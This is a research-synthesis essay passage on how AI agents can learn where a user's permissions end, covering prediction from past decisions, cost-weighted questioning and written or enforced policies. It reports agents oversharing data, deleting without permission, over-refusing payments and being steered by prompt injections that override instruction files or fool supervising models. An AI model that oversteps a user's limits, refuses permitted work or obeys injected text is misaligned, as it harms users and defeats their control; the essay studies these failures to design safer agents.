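To combine the two methods, Wu and colleagues added some of the collaborative filter's predictions to the language model's prompt, in the same format as the user's real decisions. For example, one prediction might be that the user would deny access to a Social Security number for a task that involves finding last year's tax filing. They included only predictions from score ranges with error rates below 5%, which covered 35% of requests. When they included all the predictions, accuracy fell.

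### How accurate the predictions were

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on their participants' answers. They kept only the answers "always share" and "never share", and dropped anyone who had given these answers in fewer than five tasks. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, 5,244 to share and 2,319 not to share. They split the tasks into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from those in the other four.

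In the results below, the overstep rate is the share of refused requests that the model would have granted. The last two columns show how each method did when it decided only the cases it was most confident about and escalated the rest to the user. Coverage is the share of cases it decided itself.

| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Overstep rate | Accuracy on confident decisions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
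| In-context learning | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

An assistant that always shared would have scored 69%, the rate at which people said yes. The combined model scored 85.1% and avoids most of the oversteps that always sharing would cause, but the gain from combining the methods is small. When the methods were scored only on their confident decisions, collaborative filtering did slightly better alone than with the language model, so other people's choices seem to account for much of the accuracy on those decisions.

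Whether 85.1% is good enough depends on how bad an overstep is compared with a needless block. The combined model made about 352 oversteps and 776 needless blocks, which were 14.8% of the requests that people would have granted. If an overstep is nine times as bad as a needless block, the model's errors are equivalent to 3,944 needless blocks. Refusing every request would have caused 5,244 needless blocks and no oversteps, so the model is better, but not by a wide margin. If an overstep is more than about 13 times as bad, refusing everything becomes the better policy. A ratio like that seems plausible for passport scans and bank details.

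The combined model makes fewer errors if it decides only the cases it is confident about, but this leaves much more for the user to decide. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide about 259, get 14 or 15 of them wrong, and escalate the other 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would get 149 wrong. It would therefore have been right on about 82% of the 741 it escalated, so its confidence score only partly separates hard cases from easy ones.

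The model needed surprisingly little history to become useful. Wu and colleagues varied how much of each person's history they put in the prompt:

| Past tasks in the prompt | Accuracy | Overstep rate | Needless-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

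(The ranges overlap because some people had completed more tasks than others. A task could involve several kinds of data, so one task often supplied several decisions.)

With no history, the model had only details such as the person's age, education and attitude to privacy, and it was slightly less accurate than always sharing. Adding the first few tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mostly by reducing needless blocks. Oversteps fell more slowly, but were still falling at the end of the table, where needless blocks had almost levelled off. An agent that stops learning once it seems accurate enough would therefore miss some of the reduction in oversteps, which are the more harmful error.

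### Whom the model gets wrong

Accuracy varied widely between users. The model was right more than 90% of the time for 35.4% of people and made no mistakes for 12.7%. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

The worst-predicted users did not differ significantly from the best-predicted in how much they trusted AI, how often they used it or how much they said they cared about privacy. A questionnaire would therefore not have identified them reliably. They had slightly less history, averaging 9.4 past tasks against 11.7. Collaborative filtering's confident predictions were also right less often for them, at 89.5% against 99.5% for the best-predicted users, and the language model tended to follow those predictions even when they were wrong.

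Consistency also mattered, because both methods rely on people deciding similarly from one case to the next. About 85% of participants were fully consistent in entertainment and smart-home tasks, either allowing everything or refusing everything, but only 32% to 44% were in shopping, finance and travel. The users whose decisions were predicted best tended to vary less between domains than those whose decisions were predicted worst.

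For one person, the model was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This person was generally willing to share data for smart-home, travel and health tasks, but tended to refuse for social, finance and shopping tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model overpredicted sharing in the second group when it was given more history from the first, and underpredicted sharing in the first group when it was given more history from the second.

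This user's answers followed a pattern that anyone could describe in a sentence, and a simple rule for each domain would probably have predicted them better than the model did. The model went wrong by applying a general estimate of the user from one domain to another. An agent could avoid this by keeping a separate estimate for each domain, although it would then have fewer examples for each one.

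An agent could also detect when learning isn't working. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested that a phone should track the share of its predictions for a user that are uncertain. If that share doesn't fall as the user answers more prompts, the phone can stop adding prompts and go back to a simpler rule. This check would miss a model that is wrong but rarely uncertain, so an agent should also compare some of its predictions with the user's answers.

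### Where people disagree

People's answers differ much more for some kinds of data than for others. Wu and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation of the answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the standard deviation is 0 when everybody agrees and 0.5 when people split evenly. It was 0.498 for both account credentials and employment details, a split of about 54 to 46. For music listening history it was 0.125, a split of about 98 to 2.

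This affects how much a personal model can add. If 98% of people give the same answer, a default setting works nearly as well as a prediction. Knowing the individual matters most when people are evenly divided, but that is also where the model did worst:

| Kind of data | Standard deviation | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Employment details | 0.498 | 63.6% |
| Driver's license number | 0.489 | 71.4% |
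| Payment method details | 0.482 | 59.1% |
| Travel destination | 0.259 | 95.5% |
| Fitness goal | 0.244 | 100% |
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 100% |

On sensitive data, the model mostly erred by refusing requests that users would have granted. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of such requests. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly granting, but an assistant that refuses this often can't make many purchases for its users. The model wrongly granted requests most often in social tasks, where it allowed 23.3% of those that people had refused.

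Wu and colleagues suggest setting a different confidence threshold for each user or domain, and not predicting for the kinds of data that people disagree about most. That seems sensible, but the assistant would then make mainly the uncontroversial decisions. The user would still have to make the decisions about passwords, payment details and identity documents.

### Answers the test left out

The accuracy figures cover only answers that participants meant as standing instructions. For data that the tasks needed, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%. The rest of their answers, more than half, were "yes" or "no" with a request to ask again next time, and the test excluded them.

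For those requests, the right prediction is that the user wants to be asked. The model could indicate this only through a low confidence score, and nobody tested whether its confidence was low in these cases. If it was high, the assistant would share data without asking people who had told it to ask. Even if the model correctly escalated all of these requests, it would decide only about 12% of all requests, because its 25.9% coverage would apply only to the 44.5% with a standing answer.

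"Ask me next time" can mean that the answer depends on the circumstances. Some people probably say it only because the assistant is new, and will relax once it has proved reliable, but discarding such answers makes people look more predictable than they are. Wijesekera and colleagues criticized an earlier phone study for a similar omission. The study had excluded cases in which a user refused an app a permission and later allowed it. Such reversals are common and often reflect real differences between situations.

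Accuracy here also means agreement with participants' answers. Those answers didn't always serve their interests, since they approved a good deal of data sharing that the tasks did not require.

### From imagined sharing to real actions

Wu and colleagues' participants made their choices on a website in a session of about 18 minutes, and no assistant actually shared their data. The researchers asked about privacy first so that participants would take the choices seriously, but it is still hard to know how they would answer if refusing meant their flight didn't get booked.

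In the two phone studies, participants refused 60% of requests when refusing had no effect and 24% when it did. The studies had different participants and worded their prompts differently, so the consequences may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that an assistant trained on imagined choices could misjudge how much people want it to share. The phone classifier still predicted people's answers fairly well when those answers had consequences, so people may be about as predictable in real use as in a survey, even if they choose differently. If so, an assistant should learn mainly from real decisions.

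Going from sharing data to taking other actions is a bigger step. Wu and colleagues deliberately left out actions in the outside world, which they expected to need separate treatment. A request for data is fairly easy to describe by its task, recipient and data type, and many users will face the same one. Whether Ruth would let an agent buy something may depend on the price, the seller, what she has already spent this month and whether she can return it. Few other users will have answered a request that matches on all of these, so collaborative filtering has fewer comparable answers to learn from unless somebody decides which purchases count as alike.

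Deletion raises the same difficulty within one person's history. Ruth may be happy for her agent to delete a lunch receipt but not the receipt for a laptop under warranty, and her log would record both as receipts. The agent would need to record the features that matter to her before it could learn from her answers, and it can't tell which features those are from a bare "yes" or "no".

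## Asking the user

If an agent can't tell which features of a receipt matter to Ruth, it can ask her. For example, it could ask whether it may delete receipts for things still under warranty. Her answer could settle in seconds a question that a long log of approvals and refusals leaves open.

The main argument for asking is that Ruth is the only authority on her own boundary. Her past behaviour and other people's choices are indirect evidence of something she could often tell the agent directly. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, argue that a trustworthy agent should change only what its user has explicitly permitted. If it doesn't know whether it may change something, it leaves that thing alone until the user has answered a question about it.

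Asking also lets the agent choose what to learn next, instead of waiting for an informative case among mostly routine mail. In DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, an agent invents the behaviours it would learn the most from, including unsafe ones, and has a person rate them before it acts. It can therefore learn that an action is off limits without taking it.

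### Choosing a question

Suppose Ruth's agent has narrowed her boundary for deleting mail down to three candidates, all of which fit the four decisions in her log:

| Candidate boundary | Probability | Delete a receipt? | Delete an expired invitation? | Delete a newsletter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep email from clients | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep anything she may need later | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
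| Keep everything except newsletters | 25% | No | No | Yes |

A standard measure of the agent's uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ b·log₂ b, where b is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. Here the entropy is 1.5 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy remaining after the answer.

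If the agent asks about deleting a receipt, Ruth has a 50% chance of saying yes, which leaves only the first candidate and no uncertainty, and a 50% chance of saying no, which leaves two equally likely candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking about an expired invitation gains 0.81 bits, because the likely answer, yes, rules out only one candidate. Asking about a newsletter gains nothing, since all three candidates predict the same answer.

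The agent should therefore ask about the receipt. It would probably learn much less by waiting for Ruth's decision on whichever message comes next. In an inbox where seven messages in ten are newsletters, two are receipts and one is an expired invitation, the agent would gain an average of only 0.28 bits from that decision.

Asking first about the action the user is most likely to permit can take more questions than necessary. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example in which a robot has two routes to a switch. Both routes disturb one shared object, which the user has a 50% chance of permitting. Each route also disturbs an object of its own, which the user has a 60% chance of permitting. If the robot starts by asking about one of the 60% objects, it needs an average of 2.24 questions to find a permitted route or establish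 that none exists. Starting with the shared object reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

Recent work applies information gain to language-model agents as well as robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to estimate how useful a question about what a retail customer wants would be. The robot in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also chooses what form of feedback to request, weighing the information it expects to gain against the effort of giving that feedback.

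### Asking, acting or holding back

After finding the best question, an agent still has to decide whether to ask it. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through this decision for LookOut, an assistant that looked for meetings in the email a person was reading. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the person wanted to schedule something, or draft an appointment without asking. Choosing the option with the highest expected value gave it two probability thresholds. It did nothing if the person probably didn't want help, acted if they very probably did, and asked in between. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

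The earlier comparison of acting and holding back extends to asking. Let p now be the probability that the user would refuse an action, rather than accept it. The expected loss is p times the harm of an overstep if the agent acts, and (1 − p) times the lost benefit if it holds back. If it asks, the only loss is the interruption, assuming the user answers correctly and the agent does as they say.

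Suppose Ruth's agent is considering deleting an old email thread. It puts p at 0.05, the harm of wrongly deleting the thread at 200, the benefit of rightly deleting it at 5 and the cost of interrupting her at 1:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.05 × 200 = 10 |
| Hold back | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 |
| Ask | 1 |

The agent should ask, even though it is 95% sure that she will say yes. If it can't ask, it should hold back.

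Unlike information gain, this calculation takes account of what is at stake. The question about the thread gains only 0.29 bits, because the agent can already guess the answer. Asking whether Ruth prefers to sign off with "Best" or "Regards" might gain a full bit, but she would hardly care if the agent got it wrong.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore score a question by how much it should improve the agent's decision:

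net value = (expected value of the best decision after the answer) − (expected value of the best decision now) − (cost of asking).

For the email thread, asking prevents an expected loss of 4.75 but interrupts Ruth, which is a loss of 1, so its net value is 3.75. If using the wrong sign-off is a loss of 0.5 and Ruth is equally likely to prefer either one, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.25 for the same interruption, so the agent should pick one without asking.

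Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these values by predicting how a user might answer and how each answer would change the decision. They compared this method with simpler ones, such as asking until the model's confidence passed a set threshold. Across tasks that included medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the diagnosis task, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much as in an animal-guessing game, the agent kept asking for several rounds after the agent with a confidence threshold had stopped. The method could also lead the agent to ask too much. With the largest penalty per question in one set of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

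### When the probabilities are wrong

This depends on p being well calibrated, meaning, for example, that users refuse about 5% of the actions to which the agent gives a 5% chance of refusal. With the costs in Ruth's example, asking has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between 0.5% and 80%. Suppose the true figure is 5%. If the agent puts p at 0.4%, it will calculate an expected cost of only 0.8 for deleting the thread and delete it without asking, though the expected cost is really 10. Overestimating p does less damage. If the agent puts p at 90%, it will hold back, which has an expected cost of 4.75, compared with 1 for asking.

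Calibration therefore matters most when the agent is nearly certain that the user will say yes, and it is hard to check there. The agent would need about 600 comparable approvals in a row from Ruth before it could be reasonably confident that p was below 0.5%, because even if she would refuse one in 200 such actions, there would still be a 5% chance of her approving all 600. Wu and colleagues' combined model was wrong on 5.6% of the decisions it was most confident about. Some of those errors were needless blocks, but the rate is still far too high for the agent to skip asking when an overstep is this harmful.

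Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. This is worrying because the diagnoses had higher stakes. A cautious designer could set a minimum value of p for actions that the user can't undo, so that the agent always asks about them or holds back.

### Questions that pay off later

An answer may help with many later tasks, so an agent that considers only the current task can undervalue a question. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know which seat its user prefers on flights. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and that knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, because the penalty is larger than the benefit to a single booking. Over four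 bookings, the benefit adds up to 0.20, which is more than the penalty for asking once.

Their method, active preference acquisition, values a missing preference as

value = (expected total gain over future tasks) − (cost of asking and of disclosing the answer).

To estimate how much a question would help, the agent works out how much each possible answer would improve its choices on sample tasks, then multiplies the average improvement by how often it expects such tasks to come up. It asks the questions that help most for the effort they require from the user, and stops when no remaining question is worth asking or it reaches its limit on that effort.

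The researchers tested this on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, such as a seat preference or a hotel budget. The agent started without about half of this information and did ten tasks for each user, drawn from travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. Each question carried a penalty between 0 and 1, and these penalties could total at most 0.5 per interaction. Each task earned up to 1 point, and net utility is the total score minus weighted penalties for asking and disclosure.

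| Method | Questions per user | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Value questions by the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Value questions by future tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Ideal choice, knowing the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

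Asking the user about everything was worse than asking nothing, once the burden of the questions was counted. The new method did best among the practical methods, but its lead over considering only the current task was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The difference was clearer over 20 tasks. About a third (34.4%) of the missing preferences that were worth learning, and not too burdensome to ask about, were worthwhile only because the agent could reuse them in later tasks. The new method learned 80.3% of these, while the method that considered only the current task learned 5.1%. Among the 120 users who had such preferences, the new method's net utility was higher by 0.263, a statistically significant difference.

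Learning more of these preferences isn't always better, though. The ideal method learned only 44.9% of them, so the new method probably asked about too many. In the ten-task test, 38.7% of what it asked about turned out to be useless. Its forecasts of future tasks didn't help, since it did just as well when it assumed all kinds of task were equally likely.

These were preferences rather than limits on what the agent may do, but the same reasoning applies to a boundary. It might not be worth interrupting Ruth over one receipt, but a general answer about receipts could save her from deciding on dozens. The benefit depends on whether the agent can reuse her answer. More than half of the answers in Wu and colleagues' study came with a request to ask again next time, which makes them of little use for later tasks.

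### Users who want more or fewer questions

Some people want to approve every action, while others want the agent to proceed without asking. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 31 such preferences covering 14 aspects of agent behavior. A simulated user might want the agent to ask before each action, once for a group of related actions, or never. Other preferences cover whether the agent should check with the user before trying a different tool after a failure.

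The simulated users never stated their preferences but revealed them through their behaviour. One who disliked confirmations, for example, would become impatient when the agent asked for one. The researchers tested four language models with and without a sample of the user's earlier conversations. The same four models then rated, on a five-point scale, how well each agent had matched the user's preferences. The average rating was 3.276 without the earlier conversations and 3.882 with them, an increase of 18.5%. Gains ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

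This suggests that an agent can learn how often to consult someone without asking them directly. However, the agents given the earlier conversations also had different instructions, which may explain part of the gain. The users were simulated, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences may vary more.

An agent also shouldn't treat a user's dislike of questions as permission to act. Suppose the loss from interrupting Ruth about the old thread is 6 instead of 1. Asking is now worse than holding back, which has a loss of 4.75, but acting is still the worst option, with a loss of 10. The agent should leave the thread alone, even though a user who dislikes confirmations may expect it to go ahead. Before acting without asking, it needs evidence that she would mind a mistake less, or is less likely to refuse, than it had assumed.

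### Objections to asking

Interruptions tire people, and someone who faces too many requests may start approving them without reading. The quality of the questions matters as well as the number. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare pairs of conversations in which an agent had asked the same number of questions. Their judgments of which conversation was more tiring matched a score for how worthwhile the questions were 73.6% of the time, but matched the questions' length only 56.7% of the time. Low-scoring questions included ones the user had already answered and ones the agent could have looked up.

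The researchers also limited how many questions agents could ask in simulated customer-service tasks. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. But agents could do much of the work without asking anything, and the limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that questions brought. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on attention by another 13%, with little effect on the score.

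A fixed limit on questions could be dangerous when an agent is learning a user's boundaries. In these experiments, an agent that had used up its questions went ahead without asking, although the limit didn't apply to confirmations that the service's own rules required. An agent that has run out of questions should hold back from any action that might overstep.

Some people welcome well-timed interruptions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks with many steps. 81% preferred checking the work at selected points to checking it only at the end, and doing so reduced the time taken by 13.5%. These checks were meant to catch mistakes rather than to get permission, but they show that an early question can save work later. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before LookOut offered to help, so the assistant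 waited. Ruth's agent could save its less urgent questions until she next opens her inbox.

Users may also answer vaguely or carelessly. Wang and colleagues' simulated users always gave a precise answer or refused, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may be vague or change their minds. Agents can reduce the problem by asking about a specific action and offering a few clear answers. Even an unreliable answer can be useful. If Ruth is in a hurry and approves one in ten of the actions she would refuse if she thought about them, the expected loss from asking about the thread is 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 2, which is still less than the loss from holding back. If she approved half of them, the expected loss from asking would be 6, and the agent should hold back.

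An agent may overstep just by asking a question, such as whether Ruth has a medical condition, so that it knows how to handle messages from a clinic. It could instead ask whether to keep the clinic's messages, which reveals less. Wang and colleagues' method penalizes disclosure. When they removed that penalty in their simulation, the risk from what users disclosed rose by more than half, while task scores barely changed. Even with the penalty, the agent could still ask an intrusive question before it learned that the user would refuse to answer.

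The hardest objection to answer is that an agent can't ask about a risk it hasn't noticed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews evidence that language models ask too few questions and that agents tend to make up missing details instead of asking for them. In Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues' shopping tasks, users started with an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and agents discovered only 31.1% of them even when they could ask unlimited questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open the closely related question of how an agent can recognize that an action is consequential enough to need approval if the user hasn't said so in advance.

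Treating everything unknown as forbidden would help only if the agent knew what might matter. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that their robot already has a complete list of such things, including each carpet and door. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the system asks for feedback when it meets a situation unlike those it has seen before. That would help when Ruth's agent first comes across a legal contract, but not with the laptop receipt if it looked like every other receipt in the agent's records.

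An agent can also ask an open question, as language models did in an experiment called GATE. If Ruth's agent asked whether it should be careful with any of her receipts, she could tell it about the warranty even if the agent hadn't considered warranties. She would still have to remember the laptop when it asked.

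## Having the user write the policy

Ruth could write her rules down before the agent starts work, when she has time to think about her receipts. She might let it archive anything and delete newsletters, but forbid it to delete messages from clients or receipts for things under warranty. The agent would have nothing to infer in those cases, and she could reread the rules to check what she had allowed.

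### The case for written rules

Wang, Li and Tian argue that an agent's security should rest on what users state rather than on what a language model infers about them. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, so a model that checks the agent's actions against the request has only a vague standard to apply. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the missing information isn't in the request. In a prompt injection attack, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, the text that fools the agent may also fool the model supervising it.

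A written rule, such as one that limits an agent to a single project folder, removes the need to infer what the user allows and lets software log every decision for the user to audit. Without the rule, a model would have to judge whether reading the computer's list of user accounts is relevant to fixing a web application. The answer depends on how the user has set up the computer and how much risk they will accept, which the model may not know.

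Wang, Li and Tian also point to what companies have chosen to build. They surveyed 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, along with 59 research papers, as of April 2026:

| Method | Products that use it | Papers that study it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings, such as which folders the agent may use | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 15 | 5 |
| Written policy | 14 | 13 |
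| Labels that mark which data to trust | 0 | 8 |
| A model's inference from the user's request | 0 | 5 |

All 21 products used at least one of the first three methods. Wang, Li and Tian treat this as a natural experiment in which independent teams found that people's own statements work best. The counts are weak evidence for that, since a company may choose a method because it is easy to build, and the researchers think all three methods work badly at present. Their finding that no product used inference is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model decides whether the user authorized an action.

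The argument about inference is stronger than the argument from the survey. But if Ruth writes the rules, she has to predict which situations will come up and say what she wants in each. Whether this works better than inference depends on how well she can do that and on what makes the agent follow the rules.

### Rules that software enforces and rules that a model interprets

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that software enforces from outside the model. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer of money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user first. The agent can therefore pay the son without asking, but needs confirmation before paying a new colleague also called Bob.

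The software runs the check before every transfer, whatever the model has concluded, so a prompt injection can't make it skip the check. In one test, an agent controlling a simulated household robot carried out dangerous tasks in nine of ten categories when it had no rules, including 68.75% of those that would damage property. With the rules in place, it carried out no dangerous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the same dangers, and a user would rarely know so precisely what could go wrong.

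Enforcement guarantees only what the check tests. The rule about transfers needs a list of family members, and the robot's rule about pouring needs a list of things that can safely get wet. Ruth's rule about clients would need a list of their addresses, and it would not protect a client who wrote from a personal account. A check that looks for a particular delete command would miss a program that deleted the file another way.

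The alternative is an instruction file in ordinary language, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the model reads along with its other instructions. A model that interprets Ruth's rule could recognize a client from what the email is about, and could apply rules that no simple check can capture, such as keeping anything she might need later. But nothing outside the model makes it comply, and Wang, Li and Tian compare relying on such a file to "asking the agent to promise to behave". A prompt injection can override the file, and the agent can lose an instruction from its memory during a long task.

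Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, measured how reliably a model follows a policy it has to interpret, though they used company policies rather than a user's own. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had the policy text and dealt with simulated customers, some of whom asked for things the policy forbade. It tried each task four times:

| Company | Tasks with a forbidden request | Attempts handled correctly | Tasks handled correctly all four times |
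|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 24 | 86.5% | 75.0% |
| Retailer | 7 | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Telecom provider | 43 | 72.1% | 44.2% |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. Still, the last column matters most to someone who will use an agent every day, and its figures are well below what most people would expect of a rule.

According to Wang, Li and Tian, ordinary users mostly get the less reliable kind of policy, because the enforced kind usually requires code or a configuration file. However, software enforces two of the four policy features they list that companies designed for end users: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission settings in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. These settings work by naming commands and tools, so Ruth could use something similar to block deletion but not to protect her clients.

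### Whether people can write their boundaries down

The most useful evidence on this comes from location sharing, where researchers had people write rules and then asked them whether they liked the results. *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a Mobile Social Networking Application* (Sadeh, Hong and colleagues, 2008) studied PeopleFinder, which let people share the location of their phone or laptop with chosen friends, relatives and colleagues. Users wrote rules about who could see their location, and could audit the system's decisions by looking back through past requests and marking the ones it had handled wrongly.

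More than 60 people took part in three field pilots. In slides from the same year, Sadeh (2008) gave results for the 12 most active users. Their own rules made the right decision 79% of the time, while a machine-learning method that used their feedback reached 91%. Both figures include the benefit of auditing, so the users' rules were still wrong about one time in five even though users could see the rules' mistakes.

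In a laboratory study of PeopleFinder, people were also often unhappy with what their rules disclosed, even after revising them. Yet Patil, Le Gall and colleagues point out in *My Privacy Policy* that their feedback on individual disclosures was consistent. People evidently had a boundary and could recognize it case by case, but had trouble turning it into rules. This is the best argument for learning from examples, though Sadeh thought users were unlikely to understand a policy that a machine had learned for them, and considered that a source of vulnerability.

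PeopleFinder's users had to fit their wishes into the program's format, which might explain some of the errors. Patil and colleagues avoided this by asking 103 American adults to write as many location-sharing rules as they liked, in everyday language. The participants wrote 321 statements, and the researchers judged 234 of them to be usable rules. Fifteen people wrote no usable rule, and almost 80% of the others wrote three or fewer.

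The rules also left out much of what people said they cared about. Participants ranked where they were at the time second among seven factors, behind who was asking. Yet only 12 of the 234 rules mentioned where they were, while 175 mentioned who was asking. Participants gave how often someone checked their location an average importance of 4.06 out of 5, but only two rules mentioned it. Another 17 rules amounted to a request to decide each case as it came up, which gives the agent no boundary to apply.

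This was a questionnaire about an imaginary service, and the only payment was a chance to win $15, so some people probably didn't try very hard. Someone with a real agent in their inbox would have more reason to be thorough. But they would also have many more kinds of action to think about, and their later choices could still contradict the rules they had written.

### How the first rules shape the boundary

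A later study suggests that people writing rules don't just copy down a boundary they already have. In *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues followed 33 users of Locaccino, a real location-sharing app, for three weeks. Seventeen of them built their first rules one at a time by choosing people, times and places. The other 16 started with ready-made profiles and only had to pick which friends could always see their location and which could see it only at work. Everyone could change their rules at any time. Each evening, they reviewed about 20 invented requests from real friends for places they had been that day.

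The people who built their own rules were happy with 82% of the resulting decisions, and those who started with profiles were happy with 81%. But the first group's rules shared their location in 36% of cases, compared with 51% for the second group. Small differences in how the app introduced its settings had led people to quite different boundaries. A company could use this to get its users to permit more.

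People also relaxed their rules with experience. Those who had built their own rules shared significantly more by the third week than in the first, mostly by adding rules that let a few more friends see them. The median user in each group changed their rules only once, although nearly everyone said the rules were easy to edit.

Reviewing decisions every evening seems to have helped the people with ready-made profiles, whose satisfaction rose from 70% in the first week to 86% in the third. It did little for those who wrote their own rules. Their satisfaction, at 82%, was close to the 79% from PeopleFinder, so written rules may level off at around 80% for this kind of choice. Both groups of users were small, and Wilson and colleagues' participants all came from one university.

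### What the rules can express

Even someone who knows what they want may find that the available settings can't express it. Kelley, Benisch and colleagues (2010) measured how much this matters in *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?* For three weeks, 27 people carried phones that tracked their location. Every day they said whether they would have been comfortable sharing each place they had visited with various groups, including advertisers. In total, they labelled more than 7,500 hours.

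The researchers then calculated the best possible policy for each person under six kinds of settings. The simplest was a single choice to opt in or out. The most flexible allowed rules that combined places, times and days of the week. In effect, they gave a policy credit for time it shared correctly and a penalty for time it shared wrongly:

score = (hours rightly shared) − c × (hours wrongly shared),

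where c is how much worse a wrong disclosure is than a missed one.

Suppose someone is comfortable sharing 45 out of 100 hours, 35 of which are at the office on weekdays. If c is 20, opting in scores 45 − 20 × 55 = −1,055, so this person should opt out. A rule that shares only office hours might get 35 hours right and one wrong, which scores 15. Only a setting that allows rules like this can come close to the person's boundary.

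Kelley and colleagues found the same pattern. Once c reached about 15, rules that combined place and time allowed nearly three times as much sharing as a simple opt-in. High values of c are realistic, since participants rated a wrong disclosure to advertisers at 4.74 on a seven-point scale of badness and a wrong refusal at only 1.67. When c was 100, even a single rule with a place, a time and a choice of weekdays or weekends almost tripled the sharing.

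These are upper limits, because a computer chose each rule after seeing three weeks of the person's answers, and a person writing rules in advance would do worse. The results still matter for agents, because many agent settings resemble the simple opt-in. In Yan's study, for example, participants could choose only "allow", "ask" or "never" for all deletions. Ruth would have to choose "ask" or "never" to protect her clients, so her agent could no longer delete newsletters on its own.

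### Having a language model draft the rules

If ordinary people can't write enforceable rules, a language model might draft them from a plain description. Wang, Li and Tian favour this approach, with the user editing the draft and keeping the final say. In four of the papers they surveyed, a model wrote the policy for a person to review, but none of the products in the survey did this.

Wang, Li and Tian cite a result from AgentSpec as a warning. In that paper, Wang, Poskitt and Sun summarized the household robot's dangers in ten guidelines, such as not putting things that can't be heated on a stove. They had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, turn the guidelines into enforceable rules using 25 example cases, then tested the rules on the other 225 dangerous tasks and on safe versions of such tasks. They report a precision of 95.56%, normally the share of blocked cases that really are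 dangerous, and a recall of 70.96%, normally the share of dangerous cases that the rules catch. Wang, Li and Tian therefore conclude that the model missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

The two labels appear to be swapped. The AgentSpec paper also describes 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since stopping 215 of the 225 dangerous tasks gives 95.56%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, then 215 of the 303 blocked tasks were dangerous, which is 70.96%. In that case, the model's rules missed fewer than 5% of the dangerous tasks and erred mainly by blocking safe ones.

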